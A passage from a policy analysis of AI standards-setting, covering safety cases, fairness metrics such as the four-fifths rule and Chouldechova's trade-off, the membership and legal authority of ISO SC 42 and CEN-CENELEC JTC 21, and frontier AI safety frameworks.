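ISO/IEC 27001 and UL 4600 both came early relative to the technology or threat they address, but they relied on existing methods. ISO/IEC 27001 used management systems, which companies already had for quality, and UL 4600 used safety cases, which engineers in other industries already wrote. Koopman noted that a similar approach to medical infusion pumps helps manufacturers avoid overlooking hazards. OSI's committee, by contrast, tried to settle the technology itself while a working rival was gaining users.

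A standard may therefore have to wait until there is good practice in managing or arguing about a risk, but not until the technology that creates the risk has settled. Roberts and Ziosi's case against early standards is strong for test methods and numerical limits, but weaker for higher-level rules on unsettled issues, provided that people have already tried the procedure elsewhere.

A standard also needs people outside the firm who want the firm to meet it. Customers and regulators ask for ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and a driverless truck company has to convince its customers, insurers and the public that its trucks are safe. Outsiders can ask for much less under ISO 26000. These are only four cases, all well known, so they don't show how often early standards fail.

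### Who judges the argument?

A serious weakness of goal-based standards is that they move the hardest decision from the committee to whoever assesses the developer's argument. If the committee didn't know enough to write a test, the assessor may not know enough to judge one the developer invented.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but that person can work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and whether its parts can be traced to one another, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor would notice if the delivery van's company had no evidence about dirty sensors, but might accept the braking tests without asking whether the track was dry. On a wet road the van might need 13 metres to stop, which would make the first claim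 in the table false.

Safety cases have failed in this way before. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser for endorsing the work without proper scrutiny.

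Toftegaard's doctoral thesis on the electricity sector, summarised by NTNU, concludes that regulators should combine managerial and technical requirements and adjust their approach to the firm's size and their own knowledge of the field. A regulator with few experts can more easily check whether a van passed a fixed braking test than judge a thousand-page argument.

In a new field, there may be few fixed tests worth requiring, and most of the people able to judge a developer's safety argument may work for the developers. This is a particular worry for safety tests of frontier models. A standard can reduce the problem by setting minimum tests where good ones exist, such as braking on a wet road, and by requiring an outside assessor with the expertise and access to run further tests. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires neither minimum tests nor an assessor with that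 expertise and access.

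## Can a standard decide a question of values?

Fairness has almost too many measures, whereas driverless vehicles lack good safety tests. Researchers can check in a dozen ways whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and two teams with the same data will usually get the same results. People disagree about which measure should count, and many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that standards committees could settle that disagreement. The United States has had a numerical rule on fairness in hiring since the 1970s, so there is some experience of what such a rule can and cannot achieve.

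### The four-fifths rule

Four US government bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The best-known part of the Guidelines compares the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the gap may indicate discrimination.

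Suppose a company selects 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. The women's rate is 0.75 times the men's, and a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The company can still defend its selection test by showing that the test measures something the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) treats job relevance as the central question about any screening device under US civil rights law. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law.

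The ratio is easy to misuse. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, illustrate the ratio with 1,000 successful candidates, 350 from the most successful group and 320 from the least. They divide 320 by 350 and get 0.91, a pass. But this calculation works only if equal numbers applied from each group. If 500 people applied from the first group and 800 from the second, the selection rates are 70% and 40%, and the ratio is 0.57.

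Small numbers of applicants also cause problems. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the company selects 12 men and nine women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83.

Makers of hiring software nevertheless treat the warning sign as a design target. HireVue, which scores video interviews, removes features that push its model below the four-fifths threshold and retrains the model until it meets the threshold. One of its patents describes another method, which adds a penalty to the model's error score whenever the model breaks the rule. Pymetrics, which assesses candidates with games, released a free tool that checks for compliance. Both companies are American, but British employers also use their products.

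### Would the rule be illegal in Britain?

One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that UK equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard that follows the four-fifths rule there. They report the remark without examining it.

British law has no such rule. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found no fixed ratio in statute or case law. The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government, concludes that the rule is not a meaningful test of discrimination under UK law. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 instead prohibits *indirect discrimination*. An employer discriminates indirectly when a practice it applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic (such as sex or race) at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate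 aim.

The official code of practice suggests comparing the proportion of each group that the practice disadvantages, which in the example above is 40% of the men and 55% of the women. Whether the difference is significant depends on the context, including the number of people involved, and a tribunal doesn't always need statistics.

This can give a different answer from the American rule. Suppose a test passes 98% of men and 92% of women. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the test rejects 2% of men and 8% of women, so a woman is four times as likely to fail, and with enough applicants a tribunal might well ask the employer to justify that. Conversely, a ratio of 0.75 can be lawful if the employer has a good enough reason for the test. An employer who relied on the ratio as proof of compliance could therefore be badly wrong, but these provisions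 do not forbid calculating it.

An employer might discriminate unlawfully to reach the target. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the company selects 60 men and 45 women, it needs three more women to reach four-fifths of the men's rate. It could pass three women who scored lower than men it rejected. But the government's guidance, *Positive action in the workplace*, says an employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only when choosing between equally qualified candidates. *Positive Action vs Positive Discrimination*, by the law firm DavidsonMorris, warns that a standing rule of preferring one group would risk a finding of unlawful discrimination. Freshfields' *Bias in algorithmic decision making* says some techniques for reducing bias in software may also amount to positive discrimination.

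The company could instead find that its test rewards a trait the job doesn't need and drop that part of the test for everyone, which might raise the ratio without the company preferring anybody. The interviewee's claim is therefore too broad. A standard for reporting the ratio would probably be lawful in Britain, but one that required companies to reach 0.8 by any available means could lead them to break the law.

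The rule has also lost official support in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC approved a final rule in December that rescinds the Guidelines' selection standards. The EEOC had said that its plan would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, according to an article in the National Law Review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* notes that employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices that have an unjustified unequal effect.

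The number lasted 48 years, far longer than any AI benchmark, and the EEOC stopped using it because legal policy changed, not because technology did. If ISO had copied the number into an International Standard, removing it would require new ballots, and other countries might want to keep it.

### Why no metric is neutral

A committee cannot avoid all this by finding a better metric, as Chouldechova (2017) shows in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The paper examines COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also accurately, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

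Four quantities matter here, and each of them can differ between groups:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend. It is also called precision.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, or its miss rate.
- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway, or its false alarm rate.

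Chouldechova connects them in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these two numbers gives the total number of incorrect flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

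Take a tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. If the base rate is 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If the base rate is 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The same result in people looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
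| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

With equal precision and equal miss rates, the two groups have unequal false alarm rates. Among people who would never have reoffended, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating. The developer could give both groups a false alarm rate of 20%, but only by wrongly rating another 120 people in group B as high-risk. A high-risk rating would then be correct 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B.

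The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never produces a false positive. It also shrinks as the base rates get closer. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The hypothetical tool would then have false positive rates of about 21% and 13%. A standard could allow a gap of eight percentage points, but someone would have to decide that it is acceptable.

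A judge has reason to want equal precision, so that a high-risk rating means the same thing whoever receives it, while a defendant who won't reoffend has reason to want equal false alarm rates. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Calculation can't settle which of the two to require, just as it can't settle how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

The four-fifths rule uses another idea, that groups should have similar rates of success. The tool leaves 50% of group A and 80% of group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.63, so it would fail that test as well. Chouldechova thinks equal rates make sense in hiring or university admissions but are hard to justify when predicting crime. The right metric therefore depends on the use, and countries may also disagree about it.

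Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. Suppose 100 black men, 100 black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for jobs, and a company selects 70 of the black men, 40 of the black women, 40 of the white men and 70 of the white women. The selection rate is 55% for men, women, black applicants and white applicants alike, so the ratio between men's and women's rates is 1, as is the ratio between black and white applicants' rates. But black women are selected only 0.57 times as often as black men. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found that Pymetrics compared groups one characteristic at a time, which would miss this disparity. They also found that the tests they could examine did not include disability or social class.

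### What the existing documents leave to the user

Standards writers have mostly avoided deciding questions of values. By contrast, the US standard for children's car seats runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023). Its drafters could be this specific because everyone agrees on what a car seat is for.

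Three documents deal directly with bias in AI:

| Document | What it provides | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | An account of bias, largely as a problem of accuracy | Whether an accurate system is also fair |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Sources of bias, metrics and treatments | Which metric to use, how much bias may remain, and whether a treatment is lawful |
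| IEEE 7003 (2024) | A process for finding and addressing bias | Which kind of fairness to aim for and when the result is good enough |

Treating bias as inaccuracy gives engineers a problem they can work on. If a system recognises women's voices less well than men's, more recordings of women may fix it, and hardly anyone would object. The approach works less well when the data record an injustice accurately. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation describes a company's model in which being called Jared was a key sign of a successful applicant. That may have accurately described the company's past hires. Developers of hiring models also rarely have data on how rejected applicants would have performed, so they cannot count the good candidates their models reject.

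ISO/IEC TS 12791 lists treatments for unwanted bias in machine learning. One of them, adjusting a model's outputs, can mean setting a lower pass mark for one group, which may be unlawful in one country and acceptable in another. The list is useful to engineers, but they still need legal advice on which treatments they can use.

IEEE 7003 is the clearest example of a *procedural* standard, which specifies how an organisation reaches and records a decision. A *substantive* standard specifies which results are acceptable, for example by requiring a ratio of at least 0.8. Committees are much more comfortable with procedure. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that committees tend to discuss what a proper procedure is and avoid settling the underlying ethical question.

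Even a neutral-looking list of metrics can influence which ones people use, because they are likely to pick from the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a standard could list possible metrics without setting a threshold, then wonders whether "even that is too much". Leaving metrics out would be worse, since developers would calculate them in different ways and nobody could compare the results. A list does less harm if it states what each metric does not measure.

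### Why text is harder than decisions

All of these metrics count decisions, such as who gets an interview, but a chatbot mostly writes sentences, and there may be no decision to count. If a teacher asks one for 100 short stories about nurses, making half of the nurses men would match the population, while a much smaller share would match the profession in most countries. Someone might also reasonably say that no target makes sense. A committee would have to choose among these positions before it could call any result biased, and then do the same for every other job, nationality and religion.

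The result also depends on how the tester asks. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King showed that language models are prejudiced against speakers of African American English. The models produced positive stereotypes when asked directly about African Americans, but negative ones from before the civil rights era when they responded to text written in that dialect. A developer that tested only direct questions would have missed the prejudice and reported a good score.

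A benchmark for bias partly reflects which situations its designers thought to include. Roberts and Ziosi point out that results may also not carry over to other languages, because some models apply ideas from a majority language to others. IEEE's P3419 project to establish criteria for evaluating language models will have to deal with both problems.

Fairness is easier to measure when a language model feeds into a decision. If a company uses one to filter CVs, it can count how many men and women get through and apply the older metrics. But the model's developer doesn't see those results, and the company usually can't retrain the model. As with AI agents, someone has to decide who tests the combined system, and a committee can do that without defining fairness.

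### Who should choose?

One view is that legislatures should decide questions of value, because voters can remove legislators who choose badly and courts can apply general laws to cases that nobody foresaw. British equality law depends on this flexibility. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues argue that nobody could code proportionality into a hiring tool, because tribunals weigh factors that no one can list in advance. Burrows wants Congress to write new laws on AI and relies on existing civil rights law until it does.

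Developers can't wait for a tribunal, because they have to choose a metric before they sell the product, and a law without numbers doesn't specify which one. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that makers of recruitment tools were largely regulating themselves in Britain, and often built their products around American law. So although Parliament had declined to set a ratio, private developers made the choice, and British employers got the American ratio through their software.

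A second view is that someone has to choose, and standards should make the choice visible. A good procedural standard could require a developer to pick its metric before testing, publish the results on the other common metrics too, explain the choice and name the person who made it. Countries that disagree about fairness could all adopt such a standard, since each could still set its own limits.

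But a tool can meet a purely procedural standard and still produce unjust results, much as a developer with lax limits can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. The maker of the tool in the table could choose equal precision, give its reasons, publish every error rate and have a senior manager sign off on the choice. Innocent people in group A would still face four times the risk of a false alarm, and the maker could cite its certificate in response to complaints.

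Defenders of procedure can answer that the published error rates give the complainant evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. Openness of this kind helped in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams and governments across the UK combined teachers' assessments with a statistical adjustment that kept the spread of grades close to earlier years. England's exam regulator published its method in detail. The method was meant to be fair between year groups and between schools, but many people thought it unfair to individual students, and the governments changed course after heavy criticism. But openness helped there because the public could put pressure on a government, and a rejected job applicant has much less power over a software company.

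The objection limits what a certificate should mean, but it doesn't make procedural standards worthless. Medicine offers a workable model. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that a doctor who follows a medical standard can still be liable for harm, and that courts hear expert witnesses on what was reasonable. The Institute expects something similar in the EU, where following a standard for the AI Act would not necessarily excuse a company if a court later found that it had discriminated, though it says compliance can still give the company some legal protection. A fairness certificate should therefore state which metric the company chose and what the results were, and courts should not treat it as evidence that those results are lawful.

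On the most ambitious view, countries could agree on a substantive minimum. American and British law have looked similar enough to make this plausible, since both have required employers to justify a practice that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. A minimum standard could require companies to measure outcomes by group, then justify or remove whatever causes a large gap. The model that favoured applicants called Jared would fail, because no employer could explain what the name has to do with the job.

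The best argument against this is that in 2026 the US Justice Department rejected the Guidelines' version of the shared principle, which had looked secure for decades. A committee that drafted the minimum in 2024 could have lost American support before its final ballot. Countries might still agree on something weaker, such as common formulas for selection rates and false alarm rates, and a duty to report those rates. They would still have to decide which groups to report on, and a company would have gaps in its figures if applicants declined to give their ethnicity.

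## Who writes the standards, and with what authority?

Even when a standards committee lets companies set their own limits, it decides which harms they must consider and which metrics to list. Under the AI Act, those decisions can also shift the burden of proof in a legal dispute. So it matters who sits on SC 42 and JTC 21, and what authority they have to make these decisions.

### Countries, companies and votes in SC 42

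SC 42 has grown quickly. ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing countries in December 2020. Roberts and Ziosi give 45 and 25, and the ITU counted 48 participating members in 2025. One interviewee called AI the most diverse standards work they had been involved in.

Each country has one vote, but some participate much more than others. Interviewees said that richer countries sent far larger delegations, while poorer ones often abstained because they were less involved in the work. Abstentions give the active countries more say, because a proposal for a new standard needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. That is 32 countries if all 48 vote, but only 20 if 18 abstain.

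The United States has a further advantage. ISO lists ANSI, the American national standards body, as SC 42's secretariat and Wael Diab as the committee's chair until the end of 2027. These posts matter because the committee's leaders judge when members have reached consensus.

Companies have no vote, but a multinational can try to influence several countries' votes. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several of the national committees that decide countries' positions. If 33 of 48 countries favour a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority, a company could block it by changing two countries' positions, leaving the proposal one vote short. The company would still have to persuade the other members of those two committees, and Roberts and Ziosi give no example of a vote that changed this way.

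The shortage of time is better documented, at least by the people who experience it. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Eighteen months is half of ISO's new limit for a whole project, and at five hours a week it amounts to about 390 hours.

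Taking part also costs money. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists membership fees and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds. Many of those standards refer to others that the reader must also buy. A large company can treat these costs as a business expense, but a charity or a small firm often can't.

Until recently, some leading AI developers were missing too, though not for lack of money. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. A chatbot works without an ISO standard on bias, so the company had little reason to learn the procedures. In June 2026, however, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* listed SC 42 among the bodies the company takes part in.

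The statement doesn't specify which national committee OpenAI joined, how many people it sends or which projects they work on. Its participation could range from one employee who comments on drafts to a team that writes them. OpenAI also announced that it had helped found an organisation to turn international standards into detailed assessment criteria, so it now has more reason to care what those standards require. SC 42 would gain people who know how frontier models behave, but also another member with a direct interest in lenient rules.

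### How much influence does China have?

At a press briefing on 24 November 2026, Sun Wei of China's market regulator said that China had led the development of 29 foundational international AI standards. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026) reports that the regulator had also coordinated work by 15 Chinese technical bodies on 49 standards for particular industries, such as manufacturing and smart cities. Officials described this as a shift from active participation to leadership.

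SC 42 had 101 documents published or in progress in September 2025. If all 29 foundational standards belonged to SC 42, China would have led more than a quarter of its work, but the briefing covers ISO and IEC more widely, so some may belong to other committees. China also proposed a new ISO committee on logistics and runs its secretariat. Whoever leads a project usually writes the first draft, and other countries then have to argue for changes.

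One Chinese-led document, ISO/IEC 5259-4, covers processes for data quality. Fan Kefeng, of the institute that coordinates much of China's electronics standards work, said that EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. That would be influence abroad, but it would not amount to setting the EU's rules, since JTC 21 is writing its own data quality standard for the AI Act.

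China may simply be doing what ISO's procedures invite every member to do. Leading a project doesn't give a country an extra vote, and the text must pass the same ballots as any other. Experts from 16 countries are working on the smart-city project that China leads. The briefing's count also includes standards under development, some of which may change a great deal or fail.

This disagreement predates the current figures. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that some observers saw China's conduct in standards bodies as overly aggressive, while others thought that view was an overreaction. The EU had already moved to give its member states' standards bodies more control within the European standards organisations, partly with China in mind.

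The briefing is good evidence that China is more active, but weaker evidence that it controls what the standards say. Showing control would require finding clauses that Chinese experts wanted, other countries opposed and the committee still adopted. State coordination is a more reasonable concern than the number of projects. According to Fu, the regulator organised leading companies and research institutes to head the 29 projects. A country whose experts all take their position from the government may bargain more effectively than one whose companies disagree in public.

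### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission replied in February 2026 by citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

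That result doesn't settle the matter, because an independent expert might be a consultant whose clients include AI companies. This is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A headcount also doesn't measure how much work people do. In a group of 20, if ten company experts work 40 hours a week and ten from civil society work five, the company experts supply 89% of the hours.

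Still, groups other than large companies hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work.

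The EU pays these four organisations for standards work. The average annual grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover standards on every subject, from toys to construction.

### When a standard becomes part of the law

The Court of Justice has twice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, James Elliott Construction (C-613/14), a builder blamed the crushed stone beneath a Dublin youth centre for cracks in its floors and ceilings, and sued the supplier. The contract referred to a harmonised standard for such material, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

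In 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the EU has cited it in the Official Journal. The Court stressed that the Commission requests, manages and monitors the drafting of these standards. The Commission therefore cannot easily tell critics that a standard is a private matter, since its own control is one of the reasons the standard counts as law.

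In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toys and on the release of nickel. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024 (C-588/21 P; Euronews, 2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that affects them.

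EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026, should therefore be available to anyone who asks for it. But in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that the judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, is more cautious and notes that the Court took no position on such documents.

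On the Commission's reading, the public has a right to see the text only when it is too late to change it. Before then, people can comment during the public enquiry. JTC 21's draft on bias, for example, opened for comment in October 2026 (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*). But under the emergency measures for the most delayed drafts, the committee can postpone addressing comments until the next edition.

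### May a private committee make these choices?

EU law limits the powers that EU institutions may delegate. In Meroni (1958), the Court of Justice struck down a decision under which private-law bodies ran a scheme to subsidise scrap metal. It allowed institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use they can review, but not broad discretion over policy. The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let an EU financial agency restrict short selling in emergencies, but that agency was a public body and legislation set detailed conditions for its decisions.

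In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making under the proposed AI Act would take place in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They expected companies to find it cheaper and safer to follow a harmonised standard than to interpret the law's broad requirements themselves. These bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, civil society had little influence there, and the European Parliament had no veto over their standards.

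The consumer federation BEUC wants EU laws to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), it also proposes that the Commission's internal review board check draft laws for signs that they delegate lawmaking. Corporate Europe Observatory complains in *Bias baked in* (2025) that legislators could have decided the details of the AI Act but left them to standards organisations.

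The European Commission (2025) conceded that fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge" for product standards, but said that its request required CEN and CENELEC to find the relevant expertise. It gave a fuller answer in its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, where it said that it controls the process before, during and after drafting.

| Stage | What the Commission can do | What limits its control |
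|---|---|---|
| Request | Choose the subjects and the legal requirements to cover | The standards bodies decide how to meet them |
| Drafting | Send observers, comment on drafts and demand a report every six months | It may not dictate the technical content |
| Assessment | Check the text against the law and refuse to cite it | It can't rewrite a bad clause |
| After citation | Restrict or withdraw the citation if Parliament or a member state objects | It judges objections to its own decision |

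The Commission has used some of these powers. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

This makes it hard to accept the critics' description of standard-setting as unsupervised private lawmaking. But the power to reject a text differs from the power to choose its contents, and rejection is harder when the standard is already late. In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning to write common specifications, though it would reconsider if the standards proved inadequate. With no replacement ready, it might well accept a mediocre standard.

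In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge describe the problem as a delegation dilemma, in which the EU needs the technical knowledge of private bodies but the subjects are too political for it to give up control. They compared the EU's relations with CEN and CENELEC, the telecoms body ETSI, and ISO and IEC, using documents, observations at events and ten research interviews.

A government can govern through another body by granting it authority, which it can later withdraw, or by enlisting a body that already has authority and influencing it through persuasion, funding or endorsement. The EU has more of the first kind of power over CEN and CENELEC, which EU law formally recognises, than over ISO. Hennessy and Mügge report that the EU itself admits to intervening in AI standards to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that this could damage the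 legitimacy of European standardisation, which rests partly on its independence.

The delegation problem is more serious for some clauses than for others. When a committee specifies the format of a log file, it makes a technical choice that officials can check against the law. If it specified how large a gap in error rates between ethnic groups is acceptable, it would be making policy, and an official reviewing the clause would have no technical basis for calling it right or wrong.

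JTC 21 has mostly avoided such clauses by leaving the limits to each company, as in its risk management draft. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, the text should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and tests should be reproducible. A clause that lets two companies pick opposite limits is hard to reconcile with those criteria. To meet them, either the committee would have to choose a limit, which raises the delegation problem, or the legislators would, which they declined to do.

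### What the Ombudsman found

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for papers from one of its working groups. The Commission answered that it did not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. On 26 September 2025, she opened an inquiry into the transparency, inclusiveness and accountability of the standard-setting process (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

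The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission. JTC 21 would publish experts' affiliations, working documents and minutes, and consultants would declare their clients. But under CEN and CENELEC's current rules, working documents stay inside the organisations, and participants who use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for.

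The Commission replied that its rules on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but JTC 21 could publish a list of affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. Free drafts might reduce those sales, but it's hard to see how a list of affiliations would.

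On 25 November 2026, Anjinho rejected the charge that the Commission had failed to supervise the process, finding no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation.

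She nevertheless stressed that procedures for writing measures this important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, but the Commission can press for more openness because it writes the requests for standards and funds some of the participants.

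### Wider participation without longer projects

Publishing names would show who has influence without giving anyone more of it. NIST has tried a different approach with its "zero drafts". It collects views from a broad range of people, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. Roberts and Ziosi think standards bodies could make this a more regular part of their procedures. The UK's AI Standards Hub has run a similar pilot, inviting outsiders to comment on drafts and passing their comments to the committees.

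A zero draft suits people with little time, such as a disability charity that could spend two days on comments and skip three years of meetings. But the committee can rewrite everything afterwards, when the charity is no longer there to object. Some civil society interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them meaningful influence.

Zero drafts could also shift influence between countries. NIST is a US government agency, and a draft it prepares gives American ideas the same head start that China gets from leading a project. Other countries may accept that head start more readily if their own experts help write the draft.

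Full participation costs more. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, focused and continued grants for academics and people from poorer countries, who have few sources of such funding. They also suggest better training and giving academics credit for standards work, much as they do for citations. ISO and similar bodies already offer many courses, but the interviewees rarely mentioned them as a useful way to learn the procedures.

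The main objection to adding participants is that committees are already slow, and newcomers who reopen old questions or misunderstand the procedures slow them further. If every extra participant caused such delays, committees would have to choose between being representative and being fast.

Interviewees blamed committee delays largely on patchy attendance, and an expert with steady funding can attend every meeting. Paying five people to stay for a whole project would probably slow a committee less than inviting 50 to drop in, and would give the groups they represent more influence over the text. Some delay would remain, because people with different interests raise objections that a narrower group would miss. If newcomers need 18 months to learn the process and a project can last 36 months, a one-year grant would run out before most of them were ready to contribute.

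## Which parts of frontier safety could be standardised?

Better-funded committees would still have to pick subjects that are ready for standardisation. Some parts of frontier safety look ready and others plainly aren't, and developers' frontier safety frameworks combine both. A single framework may cover who approves a release, how to protect a model from theft, and how to tell whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

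METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. A typical framework works like this:

1. The developer chooses which severe dangers to track. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.
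2. It sets capability thresholds for each danger.
3. It tests its models, usually before release and sometimes during training, and tries to draw out everything they can do.
4. If a model approaches a threshold, the developer protects it better against theft and restricts what users can do with it.
5. If those safeguards aren't ready, the developer halts the release or stops developing the model.

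The frameworks differ even at this level. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting a release, and seven gave conditions for halting development. Frameworks can still change what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal tests. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

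### What the frameworks and the risk standards each lack

In October 2025 Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. These included ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

The frameworks are more concrete than the risk standards because they list specific dangers rather than describing how to look for them. Some developers run a quick test first and a deeper one only if the quick test finds warning signs, a step the general standards rarely include. The frameworks also include safeguards designed for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release. Some provide for outside testing or for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 don't explicitly address.

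The standards are more systematic. They call for an organisation to define risk, justify its limits, state what it doesn't know, check whether its safeguards work and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers often leave these steps implicit. Several call their assessments "holistic" without explaining what that means, and most don't make clear whether those responsible for safety will have enough staff and money.

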